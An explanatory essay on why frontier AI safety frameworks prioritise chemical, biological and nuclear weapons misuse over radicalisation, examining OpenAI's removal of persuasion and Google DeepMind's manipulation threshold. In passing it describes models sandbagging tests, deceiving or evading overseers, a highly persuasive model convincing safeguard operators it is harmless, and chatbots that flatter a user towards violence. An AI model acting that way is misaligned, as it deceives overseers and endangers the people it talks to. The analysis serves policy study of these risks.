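# Why AI safety work ranks chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse above radicalisation

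## What the two risks are and how AI developers decide which to test for

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, test them before release for abilities that could help someone do great harm. Almost all of these companies test for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and most of that testing concerns biology. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains this focus on the grounds that biological threats are potentially more severe, while a nuclear weapon needs fissile material, special equipment and classified knowledge that a company cannot fully study. Companies do far less testing for radicalisation, in which a person comes to support or use violence for an ideological cause, although it can also lead to deaths.

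### Two chains of cause

The two risks differ in what AI would change about the person who does the harm.

| | Weapons chain | Radicalisation chain |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | A person or group already wants to kill many people but cannot make the weapon | A person has no wish to hurt anyone |
| What AI changes | Ability: a model supplies missing knowledge or skill | Intention: exchanges with a model shift the person's beliefs and loyalties until violence seems justified |
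| What still has to happen | The attacker gets materials, makes the weapon and releases it | The person decides to act, then finds a target and a means |
| Size of the harm | Depends on the weapon, up to an epidemic | Depends on the means at hand, often a knife, a car or a gun |

For the weapons chain, the biosecurity specialists in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) point to Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that released the nerve gas sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Nobody had to persuade the cult to commit mass murder. The worry is that AI could help a similar group attack with less expertise or do more damage. The radicalisation chain has an extra step, from approving of political violence to committing it, which many people never take.

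The two chains can also connect. Someone whose conversations with a chatbot lead them to want to commit mass murder is then at the start of the weapons chain, and could ask the same chatbot for technical advice.

### Radicalisation, mass persuasion and operational help

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether honest or not. Radicalisation usually involves persuasion, but most persuasion has nothing to do with violence, and discussions of AI risk often run the two together. They also tend to file any attacker who used a chatbot under radicalisation, which is a mistake. Here is a plain example of each thing:

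- **Radicalisation:** a lonely man complains to a chatbot about a minority for months. Its replies agree with him and add to his grievances, and he comes to believe that killing members of the minority is right.
- **Mass persuasion:** a lobby group uses a model to write a hundred thousand personally tailored messages against a new tax, and support for the tax falls by three points. Nobody becomes violent.
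- **Operational help:** this is practical assistance to someone who already intends an attack, such as advice on targets or weapons. The Irish Times describes University of Cambridge research from July 2026 on militants of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other tools for purposes that included designing explosive devices.

A chatbot that helps a user plan a shooting gives operational help, because it adds to the ability of someone who already intends to do it. If earlier conversations with the chatbot produced that intention, the chatbot also radicalised the user, but showing this requires separate evidence, because a log full of questions about ammunition is weak evidence of why the user wanted to shoot anyone.

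Help with a CBRN weapon is like other operational help in that the person already intends to cause harm. Developers treat it separately because of the possible scale of that harm. CBRN misuse therefore differs from radicalisation in two ways. The AI adds to a person's ability rather than changing their intention, and the worst case differs in size. An argument based on one of these differences may not apply to the other.

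Developers and regulators also use the term "harmful manipulation" for using AI to distort beliefs or behaviour in ways that cause serious harm, though each document defines it differently. OpenAI's definition mentions influence operations, election interference and coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. These are all forms of mass persuasion, so the definition doesn't fit the lonely man in the first example well.

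### From a threat model to a safeguard

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that new legislation increasingly builds them into reporting requirements, so a framework's omissions matter more than they used to.

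Developers start with a threat model, a step-by-step account of who could cause a harm, how, and where AI would help. In one of Meta's, quoted by METR, a small cell of people with low or moderate skill becomes able to carry out complex laboratory protocols consistently. The developer then uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its framework requires extra safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's middle tier for CBRN, for instance, if it gives a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 would provide.

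AI safety researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. The uplift is zero if a novice would have done just as well with a search engine, even if the model's answer looks alarming.

Developers then test the model by giving it laboratory problems, having experts probe it for dangerous advice, and sometimes running trials in which people attempt a task with and without it. These tests measure what the model can do, whereas a refusal test measures whether it declines harmful requests. xAI, the maker of Grok, uses a refusal test as its condition for release, which METR quotes: the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions. A model could pass that test and still have dangerous knowledge that a clever prompt would bring out. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and Meta therefore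 also test "helpful-only" versions of their models, from which they have removed the training to refuse.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison by the AI-safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, reports that Meta tested its model Muse Spark without its protections. The model scored high enough that Meta could not rule out a substantial contribution to one of its chemical and biological threat scenarios, which put the unprotected model in the "high risk" class. In response, Meta added safeguards, judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower", and on that basis considered the model fit for release.

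Meta did not have to show that Muse Spark would help a terrorist, because under its rules it was enough that the company could not rule this out. OpenAI has likewise treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they had crossed it. The same process covers cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company's Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in September 2026, and that this finding required stronger safeguards. Developers can also assess a model at several stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public.

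Typical safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering suspicious requests, monitoring accounts, checking who gets access, and securing the model against theft. Most of these depend on the developer keeping the model on its own computers. They largely fail for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because users can remove the refusal training and the developer can't monitor what they do.

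### Expected harm

Why would a company put its effort into something that has hardly ever happened? The usual answer comes from ordinary safety engineering. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take their definition of risk from an international safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. Expected harm is the probability of each outcome times its severity, summed over the possible outcomes:

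expected harm = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + … + pₙ × sₙ

A library might have a 40% chance each year of a small leak, which costs £10,000, and a 10% chance of a large one, which costs £60,000. Its expected yearly loss from leaks is 0.4 × £10,000 + 0.1 × £60,000 = £10,000. A fire that destroyed the collection would cost £50 million. If the chance of such a fire is 1 in 1,000 per year, the expected yearly loss from fire is £50,000, five times the figure for leaks, even though most of the staff will never see one.

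Now suppose the chance of fire is really 1 in 10,000. The expected loss from fire drops to £5,000, and leaks become the bigger problem. The ranking changes at 1 in 5,000, but the library's history is little help in telling whether the true chance is above or below that. A century without a fire has a probability of about 90% on the higher estimate and 99% on the lower one, so it is consistent with both. For leaks, twenty years of repair bills would give a decent estimate of the expected loss.

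Some people would still put fire first at the lower probability, because the library can mop up water every year but could not replace burned manuscripts. That view is reasonable, but it requires a judgement about irreversible loss in addition to the multiplication.

There are long records of attacks with guns, knives and vehicles, but not of engineered pandemics. Even the records of attacks cannot be used to work out what share of future attacks AI will cause. Any estimate of deaths from AI-aided pandemics or terrorism therefore depends on probabilities that are largely a matter of judgement.

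A rough formula helps to place the two chains:

expected harm = number of people who intend an attack × chance that each succeeds × harm per success

Radicalisation increases the number of would-be attackers. Technical help increases their chance of success and, if it gives them a worse weapon, the harm each successful attack does. Because these three factors multiply, doubling the number of would-be attackers adds as much expected harm as doubling their chance of success, so the multiplication alone is no reason to care more about weapons. The case for the ranking must be that AI can increase the chance of success and the harm per attack much more than the number of attackers, and that the harm from a contagious weapon can be very large.

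In practice, developers depart from a simple ranking by likelihood times severity. Google DeepMind (2025) writes that its framework should address risks "in proportion to their severity", which is only one of those two factors. Frameworks also set a minimum level of harm, which they call severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's newer governance framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A per-incident minimum gives more weight to weapons risks, because a hundred attacks that kill one person each would all fall below it, whereas a sum of expected harm would include all hundred deaths.

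### What the frameworks cover

METR's overview of the threat models in the twelve frameworks makes the ranking easy to see. Counting its entries gives this:

| Danger | Frameworks that name it, of 12 | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical or wider CBRN weapons | 11 | All except Cohere |
| Cyberattacks | 11 | All except Naver (Cohere's entry covers only malware) |
| Automated AI research or self-improvement | 6 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Amazon |
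| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA |
| Radicalisation | 0 | None |

The zero in the last row may be an undercount, because a broad category of manipulation could include radicalisation without naming it. But only two frameworks had such a category.

The counts date from December 2025 and have since shifted a little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still finds that most frameworks focus on CBRN, advanced cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour, and notes that several developers added sections in 2025, including ones on harmful manipulation. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in 2025 but lists harmful manipulation in its 2026 governance framework, which raises the number of companies with a named category from two to three. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic has gone from version 2.2 of its policy, the version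 in the comparison, to version 3.4. Anthropic's recent model reports still use thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. More change is likely because OpenAI is revising the Preparedness Framework itself, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI has added manipulation to its list of risks, but doesn't yet estimate its severity and probability as it does for CBRN, cyberattacks and loss of control (people losing the ability to direct or shut down a model). It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no tiers, so no test result can trigger a safeguard as Muse Spark's did. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing before release. This is plausible for a coordinated campaign, which leaves a pattern across many accounts, but seems weaker for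 one person in one long private conversation.

The tests that companies report follow much the same ranking. The Future of Life Institute compared nine developers on evidence up to June 2026. Five of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) gave details of biological or chemical tests. In the manipulation category, OpenAI and Meta reported no tests, and xAI reported only general measures of dishonesty and flattery. Anthropic had tested whether its model could run campaigns of voter suppression and political polarisation, but set no threshold for the result. Only Google DeepMind had outside testers examine radicalisation and extremism. Companies may also have run tests that they did not publish, which outsiders cannot check.

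The index shares the developers' priorities. Its list of priority domains includes biological and chemical weapons but leaves out manipulation, on the grounds that companies must plan deliberately for "low-probability, high-impact harms", while market forces often suffice for more routine risks. Relying on market forces looks doubtful for radicalisation, because a user who is becoming an extremist may be satisfied with the product, and the people he eventually harms may not be customers.

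## OpenAI's five criteria and the removal of persuasion in 2025

OpenAI used to test its models for persuasion under the same rules as for weapons. The beta version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) tracked four risks: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy (a model's ability to act, copy itself or do AI research without people). In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the beta with version 2 and dropped persuasion, which most other developers had never included. It published its reasons for the removal and the criteria behind them.

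### How the beta graded persuasion

OpenAI graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical. For persuasion, it compared what a model could produce with what people write and say. It reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes so much human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast. A model could produce anything up to its own level of skill with almost no effort. The grade therefore reflected the level of human persuasion that the model would make easy to produce.

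| Grade | Persuasion | CBRN |
|---|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article | As useful as a textbook or search engine |
| Medium | As persuasive as typical human content, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper | Helps existing experts create a known threat |
| High | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Lets an expert develop a new kind of threat, or lets someone with basic training create a threat |
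| Critical | Can convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, lets anyone create a known one, or carries out the whole production process itself |

OpenAI thought a model rated medium for persuasion would be like a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce for anyone running a political campaign or a scam. A model rated critical would be a weapon for controlling nation-states and interfering with democracy. OpenAI didn't estimate deaths for either grade, but for the critical CBRN grade it wrote that a new pathogen as dangerous as those in the US public health agency's top class could kill millions. It tracked both risks at the time but offered no way to convert between political harm and deaths.

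Radicalisation fits this scale badly, because the grades describe how well a model persuades people in general. If a chatbot brought one user in every 100,000 to the point of violence over months of conversation, but had no effect on the politics of the rest, a test on a few hundred ordinary people would almost certainly find nothing, and the model would get a low grade. With 100 million users, 1,000 would become violent.

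OpenAI's stated policy was to release a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and to continue developing it only if it scored high or below. A highly persuasive model would have faced the same limit on release as one that could help a biology student make a weapon. OpenAI planned to test versions of the model that it had tuned for the particular misuse and stripped of safeguards, and to repeat the tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled.

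If OpenAI followed this rule, all six releases listed in its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) scored medium or low for persuasion once their safeguards were in place. The six, whose results the company had published by then, were GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. Medium seems more likely for the later ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, remarks in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that by 2025 any decent model would be at least medium. For GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, he had guessed 1.5 for persuasion on a scale from 1 (low) to 4 (critical), the lowest of the five scores he gave it.

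OpenAI had described its thresholds as speculative. In February 2025, it announced in an update for the Paris AI summit that it was revising the framework (OpenAI, 2025). Version 2 came out two months later.

### The five criteria

In version 2, OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two lists, neither of which includes persuasion. The tracked categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and they have thresholds, tests and required safeguards. The research categories are capabilities that could cause or contribute to severe harm but don't yet qualify for tracking. OpenAI promises to work on threat models and tests for these.

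A capability qualifies for tracking if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI enables a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: there is a plausible threat model that ends in severe harm (thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage).
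- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of attacker or at that cost, using tools such as those available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure can remedy it.

This procedure differs from calculating expected harm, which multiplies probability by severity, so a very large value for one can make up for a small value for the other. OpenAI doesn't track a risk that fails any one of its five criteria. None of the criteria is a probability. To count as plausible, a risk needs only an identifiable pathway, and OpenAI doesn't say how likely the pathway must be. That suits biological weapons, because nobody can estimate the probability of their use well. OpenAI may consider likelihood in the "holistic" assessment it makes before sorting the risks, but it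 gives no figures.

The table applies the five criteria to biological weapons, mass persuasion and the radicalisation of a single user. OpenAI has not published a verdict for each criterion. By tracking biological capabilities, it implies that they meet all five, and its only verdict on persuasion concerns its definition of severe harm. A dagger (†) marks each verdict that is not OpenAI's and is based only on the wording of the criteria.

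| Criterion | Biological weapons | Mass persuasion | Radicalisation of one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes, but by a long route, such as a manipulated election that leads to civil conflict † | Yes for a few deaths; for thousands, only if the user also gets a very destructive weapon † |
| Measurable | Yes | Partly: researchers can measure changes of opinion, but these are a long way from deaths or damage † | Hardly: nobody can ethically test whether a model makes people violent † |
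| Severe | Yes | No | No, unless the user gets a very destructive weapon † |
| Net new | Yes | Probably: propaganda reached millions before 2021, but a personal conversation with each of them cost too much † | Unclear: human recruiters already did this, at a higher cost per recruit † |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Mostly no: opinions usually change slowly and can change back † | Mixed: the process is slow and others can interrupt it, but nobody can undo a killing † |

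OpenAI's own earlier reasoning supports the view that persuasion probably meets the "net new" criterion. That criterion includes cost, and the 2023 persuasion grades were based on the idea that models would make expensive kinds of persuasion almost free.

Whether radicalisation counts as severe depends on whether one adds up the deaths from separate attacks. The definition of severe harm doesn't require that the thousands of victims die in one event. If each of the 1,000 violent users in the earlier example killed three people, 3,000 people would die, which would seem to meet the definition. OpenAI does count repeated attacks for biology, where the harm it associates with the high threshold is an increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of biological or chemical terrorism. Under the same approach, many small attacks by radicalised users would add up. Nobody knows whether the real number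 of such users is anywhere near 1,000, but probability is not one of the criteria.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI explains the removal of persuasion in a single paragraph. It believes that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and it points to its work on content provenance, the technical standards and laws for showing where an image, video or text came from. It also says that, outside the framework, it forbids customers to use its products to manipulate political views, restricts political campaigning and lobbying, investigates misuse, and studies how its models affect users' emotional well-being. The framework, it writes, covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

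This leaves some doubt about which criterion persuasion failed. The reference to severe harm suggests that OpenAI thinks the damage would be too small. Mowshowitz instead concludes that the only technical ground for excluding persuasion is the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI may well have had both in mind, but the severity reading fits the text better because the sentence has a footnote to the definition of severe harm, which refers to thousands of deaths. In that footnote, OpenAI says it deliberately set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms.

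It is debatable whether persuasion falls below that bar. A manipulated election kills nobody directly, and several further events would have to follow before thousands of people died. But OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, which would cause harm by a similarly indirect route. Much faster AI research could produce new capabilities and risks more quickly than the company could detect and control them, and the harm would come from what those later systems did.

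It is reasonable to treat self-improvement differently from most political persuasion, because runaway self-improvement could make every other risk on the list worse, and OpenAI calls it potentially irremediable. Most political persuasion has no such effect. This defence is weaker for persuasion at the critical grade of 2023, because a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest could also convince the people who operate the safeguards.

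Persuasion's absence from the research categories is even harder to explain, and OpenAI gives no separate reason for it. A capability needs only the potential to "cause or contribute to" severe harm to qualify. Several of the listed capabilities lead to harm indirectly, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests.

Parts of the old category survived under other names. In the beta, OpenAI had put its tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information) under persuasion. Version 2 places successful social engineering within long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction) and deception within undermining safeguards. OpenAI therefore kept the kinds of persuasion that would help an AI system carry out a cyberattack or evade its overseers. It removed the effect of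 models on the beliefs of voters and users, which is the part that bears on radicalisation.

### Nuclear weapons as a comparison

In the beta, OpenAI graded nuclear and radiological threats together with biological and chemical ones. Although a nuclear attack would be severe, OpenAI made nuclear and radiological threats a research category in version 2, without the high and critical thresholds that it set for biology. It gave physical barriers and classified knowledge as its reasons, and repeated them a year later in its governance framework.

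The physical barriers make a chatbot's advice less likely to lead to a bomb, since the advice doesn't supply fissile material. Classification prevents OpenAI from finding out how dangerous the advice is, but doesn't affect the danger itself. Because OpenAI gives both reasons together, nuclear weapons are an imperfect example of a severe risk that failed only on measurability, but they do show that severity alone isn't enough for OpenAI to track a risk.

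OpenAI kept nuclear risk on a list but removed persuasion from the framework altogether. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous nuclear requests and tests whether they do, and it promised to consult US national security officials about how to assess the risk. Persuasion had been a tracked risk with four written grades for sixteen months, so OpenAI evidently believed in 2023 that it could measure persuasion in some form. These are only two cases, but they suggest that OpenAI removes the thresholds for a risk it can't measure well and drops a risk entirely if it considers the risk insufficiently severe.

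Difficulty of measurement therefore can't justify removing persuasion. If the problem had been a lack of good tests, the consistent response would have been to make persuasion a research category, as OpenAI did with nuclear weapons. The removal has to rest on the severity of the harm, or on its speed and reversibility.

The nuclear case also shows why the tracked categories should not be read as a ranking of the greatest dangers. A company needs measurable risks to attach safeguards to test results, because a threshold is useless when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. That is a good reason to list nuclear weapons separately from cyberattacks, but it does not suggest that a cyberattack would be worse.

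### Objections to the removal

Mowshowitz objects most strongly, although he approves of much else in version 2, including the new biological thresholds and the lower priority for nuclear risk. He had thought that including persuasion was one of the best things about the beta, and that its absence was a gap in other companies' frameworks. He traces the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion to Meta, whose framework OpenAI credits with informing its five criteria. He grants that the criterion makes some sense, because a company has less need to prepare in advance for a harm that society can cope with after it begins.

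He objects that persuasion may not remain that kind of harm. People might be unable to undo or stop it "because you (and others) would be persuaded not to". A model at the critical grade could presumably also convince people that it was nowhere near that grade. He doesn't think a society-wide response could deal with such a model, even with warning, and he believes the problem begins well below that level.

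This argument is hard to dismiss for future models, since a preparedness framework should cover abilities that models don't have yet. It is weaker for models in 2025, because OpenAI's release rule implies that they were graded medium at most. For radicalisation, something like his point holds even without superhuman persuasion. Extremist groups have long taught recruits to distrust their families and the press, so that anyone who tries to talk them round looks like an enemy. People do still leave such groups, so radicalisation is easier to reverse than an epidemic, though harder to reverse than an opinion about a tax.

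In the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions from other experts. Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, a policy research institute, said that OpenAI had previously treated persuasion as a core risk but might now leave it to society and regulators, or fold it into its existing rules on how people may use its models. He said it remained to be seen how that would work in politics, where the persuasive power of AI was "still a contested issue". His comments describe the change more than they argue against it, but they do point to a drawback. If experts disagree about how persuasive models are, regular tests by the company with the most widely used chatbot would help to settle the matter.

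Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, raised the objection closest to radicalisation. She told Goldman and Kahn that the decision "ignores context", and that persuasion could be existentially dangerous to individuals such as children or people who know little about AI. A definition that starts at thousands of victims excludes such dangers unless someone counts the individual victims together.

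Two critics questioned OpenAI's motive. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether the company was only after revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, saw a risk that companies would give a danger lower priority just as their models were approaching it. The public record doesn't settle what the motive was. Both versions of the framework let OpenAI release a model with a dangerous ability once safeguards had reduced the risk, so keeping persuasion in the framework wouldn't by itself have blocked a product. It would have required OpenAI to design tests, set a threshold and show that its safeguards worked, which takes time and money.

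### Safeguards before or after release

OpenAI's main reply is that usage rules and monitoring suit persuasion better than tests before release. Some outsiders agree, including an AI safety researcher from another organisation who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn and found it reasonable to handle disinformation through terms of service. He pointed out that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and that its risks are more amorphous and ambivalent than those of help with a weapon.

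He has a point that persuasion is ambivalent, since the same skill that draws someone into a conspiracy theory can talk them out of it. Whether a persuasive essay does harm depends on who publishes it, under what name and how often. A tester who sees only the essay can't judge that, but an investigator who sees four hundred accounts posting versions of it can. Influence operations also take time to have an effect, so a company that catches one in its second week may prevent most of the damage. But an attacker building a biological weapon might need only a few correct answers, and the company can't take them back once it has given them.

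OpenAI is probably right that monitoring does more good than a test score against coordinated campaigns, but this doesn't show that the test is unnecessary. For biology, OpenAI uses monitoring, refusal training and access checks in addition to testing, and the test results determine how strong those safeguards must be. Without a test for persuasion, OpenAI has no fixed point at which a more persuasive model requires closer monitoring than the last one. In the beta, OpenAI had argued for "proactive, science-based determinations" of when it is safe to proceed, which monitoring after release can't provide.

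Defenders of the removal can answer that a bad test is worse than none. If a laboratory experiment on opinions about tax policy is a poor guide to elections, a medium grade based on it could reassure people without good reason, and the testers might have spent their time better on biology. This seems a reasonable argument for not setting a threshold yet, but it doesn't justify giving up the research that could lead to one.

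Monitoring for patterns across accounts won't find the lonely man who becomes an extremist in one private conversation. Two of OpenAI's other measures do little for him either:

- Rules against political campaigning and lobbying apply to customers with a political plan. The lonely man has none, and he may break no rule until he asks about weapons.
- Provenance standards tell people that a machine produced an image or a text. He already knows that he is talking to a machine.

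OpenAI could scan individual conversations for signs of radicalisation, but most of the people it flagged would probably be harmless. Suppose again that 1,000 of 100 million users are moving towards violence, and that an automated detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag 900 people correctly and about 100,000 wrongly, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be right. These figures are invented, but a detector would have to be extraordinarily accurate to avoid the problem. Monitoring for biological weapons has the same difficulty, but OpenAI can also refuse to answer detailed questions about dangerous pathogens from nearly everybody and give vetted scientists special access. That approach wouldn't work for radicalisation, because OpenAI can't refuse to discuss immigration or religion with anyone who sounds angry.

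The remaining measure is the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. A well-behaved model would disagree with the lonely man in every conversation where he blames a minority for his troubles, without anyone having to detect him. For radicalisation, this is the most promising item on OpenAI's list. The company rewrote the document in October 2026 around five values, including minimising harm and respecting human agency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz finds the red lines unchanged and the document similar overall to the previous version. OpenAI said that its current models don't yet fully follow the new text. Someone still has to test whether a model follows it over a conversation that lasts for months.

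There is little evidence on how well any of this works. OpenAI publishes accounts of influence operations it has found and disrupted, and its *Safety* news page lists one from 8 October 2026 about "false front" operations. These reports show that monitoring catches some campaigns, but not how many it misses. OpenAI doesn't estimate that number in either its 2025 announcement or its 2026 governance framework.

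### The return of manipulation in 2026

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements, chiefly California's law on frontier AI and the EU's Code of Practice. It wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI did not put persuasion back into the Preparedness Framework, so manipulation more likely returned to its list of risks because of the law than because the company changed its mind about severity.

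Manipulation is the only one of the new document's four risk categories without tiers or estimates of severity and probability. When OpenAI decides whether to release a model, it reviews the tiers in each category to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it has no tiers to review for manipulation.

OpenAI attributes the gap to manipulation being a new area of systemic risk. That explanation is only partly convincing. OpenAI also describes its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, except those for self-improvement, but it published them with a note that they might change substantially. For persuasion, it could have started from the four grades it wrote in 2023. Those grades had faults, but OpenAI accepted a flawed draft for loss of control.

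The severity argument is also weaker than it was. The governance framework sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths in a single incident, and a few lone attackers with guns or vehicles have killed more people than that. If a chatbot had radicalised one of them, the deaths would count as severe under this framework, though they would fall well short of the threshold OpenAI used in 2025. The manipulation category might not cover such a case, because OpenAI defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", and a chatbot could radicalise someone without anyone having planned it.

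Neither document seems to have a successor yet. When OpenAI classified its Astra model on 1 September 2026, it still applied the Preparedness Framework and linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announces a coming revision of that framework. It describes changes to monitoring, alignment and security during training and doesn't mention persuasion or manipulation. OpenAI's safety news page lists no new version of either framework among the posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026.

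## Google DeepMind's thresholds for weapons and for manipulation

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. The current version, 3.1, dates from April 2026 and has thresholds for both CBRN weapons and manipulation in the same format, so a reader can compare them line by line.

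### Why Google added manipulation

Google gave few reasons for adding the manipulation threshold. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that it builds on the company's earlier research into how generative AI manipulates people. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*) that the company had developed new tests, including studies with human participants. Google didn't cite any incident, or any finding that its models had become more manipulative.

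Google and OpenAI also choose risks differently. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. Unlike OpenAI, it doesn't require the harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, and it considers speed only later, when deciding how heavily to protect a model. The two companies could therefore agree on every fact about manipulation and still disagree about whether to list it.

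Legal pressure may have contributed, since the EU's Code of Practice, which covers harmful manipulation, also appeared in 2025. Google's announcement doesn't mention the Code, so this is only a guess.

### The two entries compared

Google calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

| | CBRN | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A model helps someone develop, prepare or carry out a CBRN attack | Someone misuses a highly manipulative model in ways that could cause large-scale harm |
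| Status | No special caveat | "Exploratory"; Google may change it substantially |
| Ability | Gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift in reference scenarios | Can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts, over the course of interactions with the model |
| Resulting harm | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | The same, but the model need only "reasonably" result in it |
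| Recommended security | Level 2+ | Level 2+ |
| Reason for strong security | Defences against some CBRN threats are hard to build, so a leaked model could do great damage | None given |
| Reason against stronger security | The attackers who would gain most are unlikely to be highly capable thieves | The harm develops more slowly, and social defences against large-scale misuse are viable |
| Lower threshold | Yes, for attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm | None |

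The CBRN entry is easier to test against because it describes the attacker, which lets a tester measure the uplift for such a person in a given scenario. The manipulation entry has no such description, no list of high-stakes contexts and no size for a "substantial" change. Google puts no number on "severe" in either entry.

The manipulation threshold concerns people who talk to the model directly, like the lonely man whose chatbot turns him against a minority. But Google classes manipulation as a misuse risk, and it defines misuse as a threat actor using a model to cause harm. His case would fit that definition if an extremist group had set up the chatbot to recruit him, but not if the chatbot radicalised him without anyone having planned it. OpenAI's definition also excludes the unplanned case.

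Google recommends security level 2+ for both CBRN and manipulation, but this doesn't show that it considers them equally dangerous. The level describes protection against theft of the model or tampering with it. It starts from the second level of a scale by RAND and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. Google reached its CBRN recommendation by weighing a reason for strong security against a reason for limiting it, but for manipulation it gives only reasons for limiting security.

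The rules for release, which matter more to ordinary users, are also the same for both thresholds. If a model reaches either one, Google must develop safeguards, assess the remaining risk and write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. A governance body must approve the safety case before release. OpenAI has no comparable threshold for manipulation.

Google leaves itself considerable discretion. It may count in a model's favour the fact that a rival has already released an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment by SaferAI, warns that such comparisons could let standards fall across the industry. The danger seems particularly great for manipulation, because if several companies' chatbots are already persuasive, each company can argue that one more adds little risk.

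Google introduced the lower CBRN threshold in April 2026 and calls it a Tracked Capability Level. A model that reaches it needs safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk, but not a safety case. Manipulation has no lower threshold, but neither do cyberattacks, and Google says it may add more of these levels as its threat models develop.

The gap is serious for radicalisation, however, because most attacks by radicalised users would fall well short of severe harm. If a model helped someone kill ten people in a chemical attack, the lower CBRN threshold might well cover it, but no corresponding threshold would apply if a chatbot radicalised a man who then killed ten people with a car.

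### Speed of harm and social defences

Google's case against more expensive security for manipulation is a single sentence, which cites the "lower velocity of harm scenarios" and "the viability of social defenses against large-scale misuse". Google doesn't explain either phrase, but the reasoning is fairly easy to reconstruct.

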